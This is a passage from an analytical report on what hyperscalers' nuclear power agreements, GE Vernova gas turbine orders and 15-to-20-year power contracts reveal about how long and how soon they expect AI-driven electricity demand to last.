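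Microsoft has one contract for a new kind of reactor. In 2023, it agreed to buy about 50 MW from a fusion plant that the start-up Helion hoped to open in 2028. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, whereas existing reactors split heavy ones. Pendleton and Schuessler think fusion could begin to contribute by the mid-2030s, several years after Helion's target.

Helion's date is the earliest in the table and the least certain. If the contract works like an ordinary PPA, Microsoft owes nothing for power that Helion doesn't deliver. A company could sign on those terms without expecting the plant to open on time. The 50 MW involved is also a small amount for Microsoft.

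### How much of the capacity is firm?

The answer depends on which commitments one counts, because the companies have published few of their terms. The table below starts with signed purchase contracts, then adds weaker commitments one at a time. It counts the TVA contract as Google's, although TVA is the buyer.

| What counts as firm | Cumulative MW | Share of 11,350 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contracts for Hermes 2 and Helion | 100 | 1% |
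| Also the rest of Google's programme with Kairos | 550 | 5% |
| Also the whole Oklo campus | 1,750 | 15% |
| Also the first two TerraPower reactors | 2,440 | 21% |

The last two rows may overstate the commitments, because Meta's prepayment may cover only the first phase in Ohio, and funding TerraPower's development doesn't necessarily oblige Meta to buy the electricity. The confidential terms could be stricter than the public ones. But even the highest count of firm commitments leaves almost four-fifths of the capacity as options, early funding and targets, and Amazon's 5 GW makes up most of that share.

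Media reports that add the figures for unbuilt reactors to the contracts for running ones are misleading about what the companies owe. Amazon's deal for 1,900 MW from Susquehanna, which is already running, is a much larger commitment than its deal for 5,000 MW from X-energy, whose reactors have not been built.

### What a delivery date in the 2030s tests

A buyer that expects AI to transform the economy by 2028 might still accept a 20-year contract for power from a running reactor to get the first few years of supply. A reactor due in 2032 would supply nothing until after the expected change, so money spent on it pays off only if electricity is still worth having then.

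A late delivery date is better evidence of what a buyer believes about future demand than a long contract is, because sellers can insist on a long contract but can't make a company fund a reactor it has no use for. Meta chose to ask for power that would start in the early 2030s. If its managers had been sure that only the next three years mattered, they could have spent the money and effort on chips or on power plants that open sooner.

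However, the test is limited because radical change could increase demand for electricity. A delivery date in the 2030s is therefore evidence against a narrower set of beliefs, such as that AI demand will have collapsed by then, that nothing a company owns today will matter, or that AI will make electricity so cheap that nobody needs to reserve it. It is much weaker evidence about whether progress will be fast or slow.

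The cost of the commitment matters too. Suppose a company spends $50 million on early development in return for the right to buy 320 MW at $90 per MWh. X-energy expects its reactors to run at 95 per cent of capacity, so the plant would produce about 2.7 million MWh a year. If the market price in 2035 is $120, the option saves the company about $80 million a year. If the price is $60, or the company doesn't need the power, it can decline to buy and lose only the $50 million.

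An option like this could appeal to someone who is fairly confident of short AI timelines but accepts that they might be wrong. If progress is slow, the company would need ordinary electricity in the 2030s, and the option would pay off. The hypothetical example assumes an agreed price, though, which makes Amazon's position look better than it may be. Without a signed PPA, Amazon may have little more than priority over other buyers.

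The sums are small for companies of this size. The hyperscalers were on course to spend more than $700 billion on data centres in 2026. Even if Amazon had provided all of the $700 million that X-energy raised in the two funding rounds, that would be about 0.1 per cent of this total. Amazon invested through its Climate Pledge Fund, so the stake may reflect its climate goals as much as its expected power needs.

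Meta's prepayments could be better evidence, since Meta can't recover that money by declining to buy the electricity. Power Magazine says the deals shift a significant part of the projects' risk and early costs onto Meta, but Pendleton and Schuessler say agreements of this type generally involve "modest capital investment". We can't tell which description fits better without knowing the sums, which are undisclosed.

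Amazon's Indiana project is useful because it is more recent. Most of the agreements reflect what the companies believed in 2024 or 2025, but Amazon chose to fund this one in October 2026, after two more years of rapid progress in AI. The power probably won't arrive before the mid-2030s, so Amazon evidently still thinks it is worth paying something to have electricity then.

### Carnegie's total and the case that the firms are being cautious

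Pendleton and Schuessler count up to 13 GW in agreements announced by March 2026. This includes 6.9 GW of PPAs, nearly all with existing or restarted reactors, and 6.1 GW of partnerships with developers of new ones. The PPA figure includes Google's full 500 MW from Kairos, whose reactors are also new, so new reactors make up about 6.6 GW, or half the total.

Their figure for new reactors is lower than the 11,350 MW above mainly because they count only Amazon's first 320 MW from X-energy. That is sensible for an estimate of what companies might build by the mid-2030s. Using the 5 GW target instead would have raised their total to nearly 18 GW.

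They conclude that the agreements would cover less than 20 per cent of projected data-centre demand through 2035. They divide 102 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million MWh) of nuclear power a year by demand of 560 TWh, which gives 18 per cent. Reactors totalling 13 GW would produce 102 TWh a year if they ran at about 90 per cent of capacity, which is reasonable for nuclear plants.

The 560 TWh comes from the paper's straight line through the middle range of demand forecasts. The figure covers all the electricity data centres would use in 2035, including what they already use, so the 18 per cent is a share of total demand, not of growth.

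A measure of the contribution to growth should also exclude the existing reactors, since most of them already supply the grid. The new reactors would produce about 52 TWh a year, or 9 per cent of the 560 TWh. If data centres now use 200 TWh a year, to take an illustrative figure, demand would grow by 360 TWh. The new reactors would cover about 14 per cent of that increase if developers built them all on time.

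Past experience suggests that these reactors are unlikely to open on schedule. New nuclear plants have usually taken 10 to 15 years from planning to operation. The most recent American project, two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finished in 2024, seven years late and more than $30 billion over budget. A delay of that length would push Meta's first TerraPower reactors from 2032 to 2039.

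Pendleton and Schuessler argue that companies with so much money have not made larger and firmer commitments because they prefer to be customers and leave others to own and develop the plants. The hyperscalers are borrowing heavily to build data centres quickly, which leaves less for projects that pay off a decade later. A nuclear accident could also damage their reputations, and the United States still has nowhere to store spent fuel permanently. Pendleton and Schuessler argue that the companies have so far not provided the kind of financial backing that would let a developer take orders for a whole fleet.

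The small share of firm commitments is better evidence of what the companies think about new reactors than about AI. A company that was certain of its demand in 2040 might be just as cautious if it doubted that a start-up could build a reactor on budget. The caution therefore doesn't show that the companies privately expect AI demand to fade, or the world to change beyond recognition, before the reactors open.

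The companies' need for power this decade is much clearer, and new reactors can meet almost none of it. Microsoft, Amazon and others have sought or received permits to build gas plants at their data centres.

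## What do gas turbine orders show about how soon and how long power is wanted?

Gas plants can supply much of the power that new reactors can't deliver this decade, but buyers have to reserve turbines years ahead. The three largest manufacturers are GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. GE Vernova reports every quarter how many gigawatts of gas turbines its customers have ordered or reserved, and roughly which years' production it has sold.

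Those figures are good evidence of how soon customers want power but weaker evidence of how long they will want it, because an order doesn't commit the buyer to running the turbine for any set period. The buyer owns the machine and can run it for decades, resell it or leave it idle.

### How a company buys a turbine

Turbine buyers often start with a slot reservation, paying a deposit to claim part of a manufacturer's future production before they place a firm order. In February 2026 the Canadian electricity producer Maxim Power reserved a slot for one of GE Vernova's large turbines and its generator. Maxim must pay a nonrefundable deposit in 2026 and will negotiate the turbine's price later, according to Root in *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030*.

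Maxim has bought little more than a place in the queue for turbines. Its price could still rise, and it loses the deposit if it decides not to buy. A reservation on these terms is close to an option, like Amazon's right to buy the output of X-energy's first reactors.

The reservation becomes a firm order once the project is ready to go ahead. Scott Strazik, the chief executive of GE Vernova (2026), told analysts in July that the company doesn't book an order until the customer has a firm path to building the plant, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. The manufacturer later ships the turbine, and the owner must then install it and commission it (bring it into service).

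It takes years to go from reserving a turbine to running a plant. In the last quarter of 2024, Oglethorpe Power, which generates electricity for a group of cooperatives, reserved a turbine slot for a plant in Monroe County, Georgia. GE Vernova expected to book the order in 2025, and Oglethorpe expected the plant to start commercial operation in 2029.

A larger deposit on a turbine reservation is stronger evidence that the buyer expects to need the turbine. In the second quarter of 2026 GE Vernova took in $6.4 billion of cash from working capital, mainly from down payments on gas turbine orders and reservations and from orders for grid equipment. The deposit per turbine can't be calculated from that total because it includes other cash. But the total is only about 4 per cent of what the hyperscalers were on course to spend on data centres in an average quarter of 2026, and most of GE Vernova's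 customers aren't hyperscalers. A large technology company could therefore probably reserve several turbines without being at all sure that it would need them.

Cancelling a firm order presumably costs more than abandoning a reservation, but Strazik gave no cancellation terms in July. Treating the two as separate kinds of evidence is therefore safer than relying on the total.

### How far ahead customers are buying

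The table shows GE Vernova's gas turbine contracts at the end of each quarter. The 2025 figures come from the results it presented in January (GE Vernova, 2026), and the latest total comes from its 28 October announcement (GE Vernova, 2026).

| End of quarter | Firm orders (GW) | Slot reservations (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 33 | 29 | 62 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
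| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |
| September 2026 | – | – | 122 |

The total nearly doubled in a year. In February, Root reported that GE Vernova was projecting 100 GW by the end of 2026. The company reached that level by the end of March and now expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year.

Most of the growth up to June came from reservations, which more than doubled while firm orders rose by about 60 per cent. Strazik expected many customers to convert their reservations into firm orders in the second half of 2026, so that firm orders would overtake reservations. If that happens, the total will be better evidence of what customers intend to build.

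Growth slowed in the third quarter. GE Vernova signed contracts for 21 GW in the first quarter and 20 GW in the second. In the third, the total rose by only 6 GW. If the company shipped the 5 GW it had planned, it signed about 11 GW. Customers may have become more cautious or less interested in the distant slots that remained. One quarter isn't enough to tell, and the forecast of 130 GW implies that signings will pick up slightly.

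*GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that GE Vernova was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031. In July, the company expected to end the year mostly sold out through 2030, with more than half of its 2031 production also sold. These dates fit its planned output of 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Assuming 27 GW in 2029, the four years total 101 GW. Contracts for 130 GW would take up all of that and nearly all of 2031's production if every reservation became an order.

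Customers have been slower to commit to 2032. Strazik said discussions were active but the company needed more time before it could say when customers would sign. When an analyst asked whether orders would peak in 2026, he said he expected the contracted total to keep growing in 2027, but much would depend on how many years ahead customers were ready to buy.

Customers will pay to reserve a turbine about five years before it ships, but few have yet done so six years ahead. Companies reserve early because they fear having to wait, so a company that thinks it can order a turbine in 2031 for delivery in 2036 has no reason to reserve it now. The five-year lead therefore doesn't mean that customers expect demand to last only five years.

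### Who the turbines are for

In July, GE Vernova attributed only about 20 per cent of the 116 GW it had under contract, or about 23 GW, to data centres, although press coverage often links the turbine shortage to AI. The rest was for traditional customers, such as utilities and independent power producers. The contracts covered about 100 customers in 26 countries.

Some of this demand has little to do with American AI companies. GE Vernova has more than 10 GW of large turbines running or on order in Taiwan, and Strazik described strong demand in Saudi Arabia and efforts in Mexico to rebuild the electric grid. These countries would still have reasons to want power plants if AI slumped, though they might be able to buy turbines more cheaply.

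But the 20 per cent probably understates data centres' share of demand. In April GE Vernova (2026) described the other 80 per cent as contracts "with traditional customers", which suggests that it sorts contracts by who signs them. When a data centre asks a utility for power, the utility may order a turbine, build a plant and recover the cost through its electricity rates. Entergy, for example, is building gas plants in Louisiana for Meta. GE Vernova would count a turbine ordered this way as a traditional order, even if the utility would never have bought it without the data centre.

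If a quarter of the traditional orders were for utilities expecting new data centres, data centres would account for 40 per cent of the total (20 + 0.25 × 80), or about 46 GW. The quarter is an assumption, and the true share may be well above or below it.

GE Vernova's orders for grid equipment give some support to the idea that data centres create demand for turbines indirectly, by buying power from utilities. In the first half of 2026, data centres placed more than $5 billion of its roughly $14 billion in orders for equipment such as transformers and switchgear, a much larger share than they placed of its turbine orders. One would expect this difference if many data centres rely on utilities, because they need grid equipment even when someone else generates their electricity.

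Utilities' orders, however, are poor evidence of how long an AI company expects to need power. If a data centre closes, the utility can use the plant to serve other customers, and regulators may let it recover the cost from those customers. It can therefore reasonably order a turbine that will run for decades even if the AI company has promised to buy power for a much shorter time.

### Small turbines first, large ones later

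Manufacturers sell two main types of gas turbine. Heavy-duty turbines can produce hundreds of megawatts each and suit plants that run most of the time. Aeroderivative turbines, which are based on aircraft engines, usually produce tens of megawatts. They are less efficient than the best large plants, but they can be running much sooner.

In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivatives and 52 heavy-duty units. Strazik said some customers were buying aeroderivatives to use until they could install heavy-duty turbines. Bridge power is generation that a company installs quickly to run a site until a larger plant or a grid connection is ready.

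Small turbines have to supply power for longer than the difference in shipping dates, because heavy-duty turbines take longer to commission. In an example Strazik gave, a small aeroderivative turbine ships 24 months before a heavy-duty one. Commissioning takes about six months for the aeroderivative but can take 18 months for the heavy-duty turbine, so the aeroderivative could be running about three years before the heavy-duty turbine starts.

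Strazik expects heavy-duty turbines that ship in 2030 and 2031 to enter service in 2032 and 2033. Meta and TerraPower hope to have their first reactors running at about the same time, so large gas turbines ordered now are no longer a quick alternative to nuclear power. The turbines still carry far less technical risk, because GE Vernova already has about 130 of its largest model, the HA, in operation.

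A customer that buys both aeroderivative and heavy-duty turbines wants power as soon as possible and expects to still want it after 2032. If it thought its need would last only three or four years, it could buy the aeroderivatives alone and sell them afterwards. The heavy-duty order suggests that the buyer expects a longer need, for the same reason as an agreement for a reactor due in the 2030s, and it is better evidence if the order is firm. But Strazik didn't say how many of these customers were building data centres, and a utility might buy both types to serve a growing city.

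Buying both also makes sense for a company that doesn't know how long AI demand will last. If demand collapses in 2030, the company may be able to sell the small turbines, or it can keep them for backup. If demand keeps growing, it already has a place in the queue for a more efficient plant.

### xAI and the cost of waiting

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the best-known example of a buyer that put speed first. To run its Colossus data centres it installed gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, and in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi.

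Patel and Dean, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, point out that Musk didn't yet have an AI company when a traditional hyperscaler would have had to commit to building capacity. xAI therefore had to catch up with companies that had planned years ahead. It could not do that by waiting for new generation on the grid, because connecting a large new power source takes more than five years, a delay that on-site turbines avoid.

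Patel and Dean estimate that the chips for a gigawatt of AI computing cost about $30 billion, and they assume the chips lose their value in three years. On those figures, each month the chips sit idle waiting for power wastes about $830 million ($30 billion ÷ 36). They put chips at about 65 per cent of the total cost and power generation at about 7 per cent, so generation costs about $3.2 billion. A company could pay double for generation and still save money if the power arrived four months sooner, because it would avoid wasting about $3.3 billion on idle chips.

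This assumes the company already has the chips and that customers want their output. It also leaves out fuel, which may cost more with small turbines. Still, the difference is large enough to explain why a company would accept expensive or inefficient generation to avoid a delay of a year or more.

xAI's turbines are strong evidence that it wanted power quickly, but they tell us almost nothing about its expectations for the 2040s. If a few months of earlier operation can cover the extra cost of fast generation, the buyer doesn't need a view about whether the turbines will be useful in their tenth year. Nor do the turbines show that xAI has short timelines. A company that expected AI to develop slowly, but thought it would lose its customers to OpenAI if it started late, would have had the same reason to hurry.

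### What the manufacturers are risking

Manufacturers have more reason than most of their customers to ask how long demand will last. Patel and Dean argue that a new factory for equipment such as turbines has to pay for itself over decades, so at the industry's usual profit margins it is worth building only if AI demand lasts for 10 to 30 years.

Turbine manufacturers have overestimated demand before. In the early 2000s, American electricity demand seemed about to surge, so GE, Siemens and others greatly expanded production. Demand then collapsed, and according to Patel and Dean, the spare capacity almost bankrupted the manufacturers.

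Suppose GE Vernova can make 30 GW of turbines a year by 2030, as it currently plans, and a similar collapse then cuts new orders to 10 GW a year. Once it worked through its existing orders, two-thirds of its capacity would be idle. A long order book would delay this only if customers kept their commitments. If they abandoned half of the 63 GW they held in reservations in June 2026, GE Vernova would lose about a year's work at the 2030 rate.

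Even so, the company is expanding quickly. It shipped about 3 GW a quarter in the first half of 2026 and planned to ship 5 GW a quarter, or 20 GW a year, from July. It aims for 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, two and a half times its rate in early 2026.

But it is limiting its potential losses by adding machines, workers and automation to its existing factories instead of building new ones. It expected to have installed about 400 new machines by the end of 2026 and will need more to reach 30 GW, but Strazik called the further spending modest. Customers' down payments will cover all of that further spending.

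If orders for new turbines fell, GE Vernova could also use the new capacity to make parts for existing ones. Its HA turbines need a major overhaul every four years when they run continuously. In July it had about 325 of them in service, being commissioned or under contract, so it will have far more overhauls to do by the mid-2030s than it has now. Strazik said the company would eventually need some of its added capacity for this work.

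GE Vernova earns money from servicing gas turbines, so it has a financial interest in how long customers keep running them. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025 reports that about 1,800 of its gas turbines were under long-term service agreements, with an average of about 10 years left. The company expects service revenue to grow well into the 2030s. That forecast reflects continued use of gas plants in general, most of which don't depend on AI.

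Customers' deposits reduce GE Vernova's risk, but they also make its finances look stronger than they may be in a few years. The company raised its 2026 free cash flow forecast from $11.5–12.5 billion in July to $16–17 billion in October. Zonebourse (2026) reports that Bernstein analysts questioned how long such exceptional cash flow could last, because so much of it came from working capital. Deposits bring in cash now for turbines the company must still pay to build, so this source of cash will shrink when the order book stops growing, even if the factories are full.

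### Are the manufacturers planning for AGI?

Patel and Dean wrote in 2025 that the companies that supply turbines and other equipment to data centres are "not AGI pilled", meaning they aren't convinced that artificial general intelligence is close. Strazik seemed at first sight to suggest otherwise in July, when he said the electric power industry was "in the early stages of a multi-decade growth opportunity" and described an investment "super cycle".

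However, someone could expect decades of growth without expecting AGI, or even AI much more capable than today's. Strazik attributed the demand to economic growth, grid modernisation, electrification and the need for reliable power, as well as to data centres. A manufacturer that took short AGI timelines seriously would have to plan for much larger swings in demand. Its customers might want several times as many turbines by 2031, or they might have no use for the ones they had ordered.

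GE Vernova's spending also suggests that its managers expect a less dramatic rise in demand. In the first half of 2026 it invested $1.4 billion in research, development and capital projects across the whole company, and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. In October its board doubled its limit on share buybacks to $20 billion. If its managers expected demand to surge, they could have put more of that money into new factories.

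Turbine makers may have other reasons for not building new factories. Expanding too far could bring down turbine prices, which have been rising. GE Vernova's orders in the first half of 2026 were priced more than 20 per cent above those in the last quarter of 2025, although part of the increase reflected a different mix of equipment. The company also depends on suppliers for large metal castings and forgings, and its customers depend on a limited number of firms that can build power plants. A new factory would be of little use if no one could install its turbines. The lack of new factories is therefore only modest evidence of what GE Vernova expects of AI demand.

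Patel and Dean thought that AI companies could overcome this caution by paying more. They estimated that the three largest manufacturers expected to earn $100 billion from about 100 GW of gas turbines over five years, and were investing a combined $5 billion a year across all their divisions. If buyers paid $200 billion for the same turbines, the extra money would cover 20 years of that investment. The manufacturers would then not need to expect demand to last, because a few years of very high profits would pay for the factories.

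Customers are paying higher prices and putting down deposits early, but they are not paying double. Even so, GE Vernova alone now plans to make 20 GW of turbines a year, as much as Patel and Dean's figures implied for all three manufacturers together. Patel and Dean seem to have been right that suppliers can expand quickly without sharing their customers' expectations of AI, but they underestimated output.

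GE Vernova can expand without deciding whether AI demand will last for 30 years, because it has contracts for several years of production, deposits to pay for new machines, and overhauls to keep those machines busy later. Its plans for 2030 therefore don't show that it has made that decision.

GE Vernova's largest recent long-term bet is outside the turbine business. In October it agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, which makes components for high-voltage grids. The price is 13 times what GE Vernova expects Trench to earn in 2028, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Without growth or cost savings, Trench would take until about 2040 to earn that back. Trench sells to more than 800 utilities and hyperscalers, and the utilities will need to maintain and replace their grids whatever happens to AI.

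## Why do the contracts run for 15 to 20 years?

A company that buys a gas turbine can decide how long to run it, but one that buys a plant's output has to agree on a contract length with the plant's owner, who often has to satisfy a lender. If the owner's finances determine the length, it is weak evidence of how long the buyer expects to need the power. Two ways to check are to work out what a shorter contract would cost and to look at how long technology companies' power contracts ran before the AI boom.

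### How a new plant gets its money

Developers often build power plants with project finance, in which lenders are repaid from the income of a single project rather than from the parent company's other assets. The developer first pays for site studies and permits, mostly with its own money. It then sets up a separate company to own the plant, and that company signs a PPA. Banks estimate how much the PPA will bring in each year after fuel and staff costs, and lend an amount that this income can repay with some margin. The loan covers much of the construction cost, and interest builds up for several years before the plant earns anything. Once the plant runs, the buyer's payments cover the running costs first, then the debt, and the owners keep what is left.

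Lenders want their money back before the power contract ends, because after that the plant's income depends on a market price that nobody can reliably forecast. A loan that takes 18 years to repay therefore needs a contract of about 18 years or longer.

The contract also depends on the buyer being able to pay through its last year, so a buyer with strong credit lowers the interest rate. According to *Exploring the New Math Puzzle of a PJM Intervention*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Microsoft, Google and Amazon are the companies most likely to be able to absorb a 15-year liability. Firms that rent out data-centre space often have fixed-price contracts with their tenants and lack the credit to take on such a liability. A long contract may therefore reflect the buyer's wealth more than its foresight.

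Meta said in January 2026, in a statement quoted by Pendleton and Schuessler, that its nuclear agreements give its partners "business certainty", so that they can "raise capital to move forward with these projects". A company that would rather buy power than own the plant has to give the plant's owner something to borrow against, and a long contract does this.

### What a shorter contract would cost

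Suppose a plant costs *C* to build, the owner needs a return of *r* a year, and the contract lasts *n* years. The annual payment that recovers the whole cost by the end of the contract is *C* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

The uprates that Constellation is carrying out for Google cost about $4.8 million per megawatt. If each megawatt produces 8,000 MWh a year, the buyer would have to pay the following amounts for the capital cost alone, before fuel and staff:

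| Length of contract | Price per MWh at a 6% return | Price per MWh at a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $142 | $158 |
| 10 years | $82 | $98 |
| 15 years | $62 | $79 |
| 20 years | $52 | $70 |

Lengthening a contract from five years to ten saves about $60 per MWh, but lengthening it from 15 to 20 saves less than $10. A 15-year contract already provides most of the benefit of a longer one, which may be one reason few contracts run much beyond 20 years.

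The required return affects the price almost as much as the term does. A buyer whose credit lowers the required return from 10 to 6 per cent could pay the same $70 under a contract of just over 12 years. The hyperscalers could therefore have used their credit to get shorter contracts instead of cheaper ones.

The table also assumes that the owner counts on no income after the contract ends. An owner willing to take some risk would accept a lower price. If it expects to earn $30 per MWh above running costs for another ten years, the price of a ten-year contract at a 6 per cent return falls from $82 to $65. The length of contract an owner needs therefore depends partly on how confident it is about electricity prices in the 2040s, and owners that nearly closed their reactors a few years ago may not be very confident.

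### Old reactors and 20-year licences

Financing is a weaker explanation for the contracts with old reactors, because their owners paid for them long ago. Even a restart is cheap compared with a new plant. If Microsoft pays $110 per MWh for Three Mile Island's output, the low end of Jefferies' estimate, and the reactor costs $50 per MWh to run, a deliberately cautious assumption, Constellation would earn about $430 million a year after running costs. That would repay the $1.6 billion restart with 6 per cent interest in between four and five years. Unless the price is much lower than Jefferies estimated, Constellation doesn't need a 20-year contract to recover the cost of the restart.

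A more plausible reason is that licence renewals last 20 years, and an owner may not think one worth pursuing without a customer for the whole period. The Clinton plant's history fits this explanation. The National Governors Association's *NGA Nuclear Dispatch* says that Clinton lost money for years and was set to close in 2017 until state incentives kept it open, and that Meta's contract in effect replaces those incentives. The incentives gave the plant about ten more years, while Meta's contract lasts as long as its licence renewal.

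Amazon's contract at Susquehanna may also follow the licence. It ends in 2042, when the licence for the first of the plant's two reactors expires, so the end date may not reflect any particular view Amazon has about demand after that. But Microsoft's contract at Three Mile Island and Meta's at Davis-Besse both run well past the current licences, so 20 years may also be partly an industry habit.

Buyers have their own reasons to want long contracts. The National Governors Association says hyperscalers value the long-term price stability of nuclear power, and Pendleton and Schuessler note that a contract gives buyers certainty in a market where demand may outstrip supply. In the PJM region, capacity costs rose more than sevenfold over three annual auctions, according to the Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026). A buyer that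 wants protection from such increases must expect to keep using electricity, but not necessarily more of it.

### Contracts signed before the AI boom

If technology companies were already signing 20-year power contracts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the AI boom can't be the reason today's contracts are so long.

Technology companies were already signing power contracts this long in the early 2010s. In 2010 Google agreed to buy the output of a 114 MW wind farm in Iowa for 20 years, and in 2013 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for a 110 MW wind farm in Texas. Amazon's 2015 contract for a 150 MW wind farm in Indiana ran for 13 years. These are only three examples, and many corporate contracts were shorter.

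According to Stout's figures, typical terms have lengthened by five to eight years since demand for capacity outran supply, though 20-year contracts existed before then. The shortage depends on what buyers expect, since they wouldn't compete for power they had no use for. But a shortage this decade is enough to let sellers ask for longer terms, whatever buyers think about the 2040s.

Other features of the contracts have changed far more than their length:

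- **Volume.** Google's Iowa wind farm would produce about 350,000 MWh a year if it averaged 35 per cent of its capacity. Amazon's contract at Susquehanna will supply about 15 million MWh a year at full volume, or more than 40 times as much.
- **Price.** Microsoft has agreed to pay more than the market price for a reactor that closed because its power was too expensive.
- **Technology.** A wind farm can help a company meet a climate target, but it can't supply a data centre around the clock. The older contracts said little about how much computing the buyers expected to do.
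- **Waiting.** Microsoft signed for its Texas wind farm before anyone had built it, so paying for a plant that isn't yet running is not new. But wind farms take a year or two to build and use proven machines. Meta is now putting money into reactors that might deliver power in 2032 and that nobody has yet operated commercially.

Each of these is better evidence about AI than the length of the contracts is. A company that signs for 40 times as much electricity must have raised its estimate of how much it will need, at least for the first years of delivery.

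### A 15-year term that governments chose

In 2026 the grid operator PJM proposed to buy new generating capacity under contracts of up to 15 years. Technology companies were meant to pay for the capacity, but they had not chosen the length of the contracts.

PJM normally uses advance auctions to pay power plants for being available, with each auction covering one year. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) concluded that prices set for one year at a time are not enough to attract investment in new plants. The July 2026 auction, for the year starting in mid-2028, secured 6,831 MW less capacity than PJM considers necessary for reliability.

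Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already proposed a remedy with three power producers, Calpine, Constellation and Talen. Their *Joint Stakeholder Package* (2025) would let plants offer capacity for "up to 7 years" if an auction fell more than 2 per cent short, and PJM would accept shorter offers first. The arrangement would expire after the auction for 2031/32, so the last commitments would end in about 2038.

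Two months later, the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states jointly urged PJM to guarantee new plants' revenue for 15 years instead, and to make data centres pay "whether they show up and use the power or not". They wanted the procurement to start by September 2026.

Few of those PJM consulted in February took 15 years as their starting point. In the responses PJM (2026) published, the staff of New Jersey's utility regulator said the term should depend mainly on what generators need to finance new plants. They understood that the industry considered seven years viable and proposed starting there. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, suggested about ten. New Jersey's Division of Rate Counsel, which represents customers, wanted the companies bidding for the power to decide how long to commit. But the 15-year figure lasted, and the PJM Independent Market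 Monitor (2026), which watches the market for abuse, also used it in a proposal in June.

According to *ANATOMY OF A DELAY*, a blog post by mestes, a lawyer who writes about the grid, PJM's members voted on 13 proposals on 30 June and only one got enough support. That proposal was voluntary, and PJM's board thought it would bring in too little capacity. The board had its own version filed with FERC on 31 July.

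That version capped the average price at $555 per megawatt per day. A plant paid at the cap would receive about $203,000 per megawatt each year. If the plant cost $2 million per megawatt and its owner needed an 8 per cent return, 15 years of payments would cover about 87 per cent of the cost, and seven years would cover about 53 per cent. The owner would have to earn the rest by selling electricity, so it would depend much more on market prices with a seven-year commitment. This seems a good reason for a plant developer to want 15 years, and it doesn't depend on how long AI demand will last.

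#### Who would pay

On 29 September FERC accepted the 15-year limit but suspended the plan for five months. The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* says FERC was not satisfied with how PJM proposed to divide the costs among local areas, what a transmission owner would owe if it left PJM, or how much collateral PJM would require. New plants would have to be in service by the year that starts in mid-2032, so the last commitments could run until 2047.

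Technology companies might not bear the cost. PJM would charge the utilities and retailers that supply electricity, and state regulators would decide which customers pay. In a May letter to governors, PJM (2026) warned that without state rules it was unclear who would pay. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents that state's households, told FERC that customers other than the technology companies could end up paying. It also argued that PJM had admitted in its filing that 15-year commitments were unnecessary for any short-term reliability problem.

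PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) says bidding would open on 1 March 2027, contract terms would still be up to 15 years, and PJM would buy less if data centres signed their own contracts for new capacity. PJM would divide the costs among areas according to their forecast growth in large loads such as data centres.

Jefferies analysts estimated that PJM's target could fall from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the price cap, that would reduce the total cost over 15 years from about $21 billion to about $2 billion.

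Utilities may have learned that some data centres are late or will never open. They may also have become more careful once a high forecast would cost their areas money. The forecast for 2028 seems to have changed a lot within months, while PJM was still proposing commitments that could last into the 2040s. The people who chose the 15-year term can't have based it on a reliable forecast of demand that far ahead.

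### Could the buyers have insisted on less?

A company that expected demand to be short-lived could refuse a long contract or offer a higher price for a short one. On this argument, the hyperscalers' willingness to sign for 20 years is still some evidence that they expect demand to last.

AI companies can probably afford shorter terms. At a 6 per cent return, recovering the plant's cost in five years instead of 20 adds $90 per MWh, or about $720 million a year for a gigawatt. Patel and Dean's estimates imply that the chips for a gigawatt of AI computing lose about $10 billion of value a year, so the premium for a five-year contract would be about 7 per cent of that loss. A company convinced it would not need the power after 2032 could pay that premium.

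But the buyer might not want a five-year contract. If it recovers the whole cost of the plant, it is as expensive, in present value, as a 20-year contract that does the same. After five years, the seller has a fully paid-for plant and the buyer has no right to its power. With the 20-year contract, the buyer can resell the power it doesn't need, and it is better off than with the short contract if the market price is above the plant's running costs. So even a buyer that cares only about the first five years could reasonably choose 20, unless the seller discounts the short contract to reflect what the plant will earn later.

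The seven-year proposal is the best sign that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would sometimes like shorter commitments, but it isn't very strong evidence of how long they expect demand to last. They said they wanted to limit long-term effects on PJM's market, and the proposal covered capacity that PJM would procure, not plants they had chosen. Constellation and Talen also own existing plants that would have to compete with new ones built on guaranteed revenue, so they had their own reason to keep the guarantees short. And Microsoft doesn't seem to have fought the 15-year plan. In statements collected by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked Donald Trump and the governors for their announcement.

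A company can also avoid a long power contract by buying from its local utility, although some utilities now set minimum terms for large customers. The shortest signed nuclear deals last only a little under 20 years. Amazon's contract at Susquehanna lasts about 17 years from signing, and Google's financial agreement with Constellation lasts 15.

Google signed its 15-year financial agreement and its 20-year PPA with Constellation at the same time. The PPA supports investment in uprates, while the financial agreement doesn't fund any announced plant. Its shorter term suggests that financing explains part of the PPA's length. But Google still committed to 15 years with apparently nothing to build, so either Constellation wanted a steady customer for that long or Google wanted protection from high prices into the 2040s.

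## What would a company lose if it no longer needed the power?

A company that accepts a 20-year contract mainly to secure the first few years of power is betting that it can afford to get out of the rest. If leaving is cheap, the contract's length is weak evidence of how long the company expects to need electricity. The buyer's unwinding loss is what it loses by ending a contract early or reselling power it no longer needs. The hyperscalers haven't published the exit terms of their nuclear contracts, so outsiders can only estimate this loss.

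### The ways out

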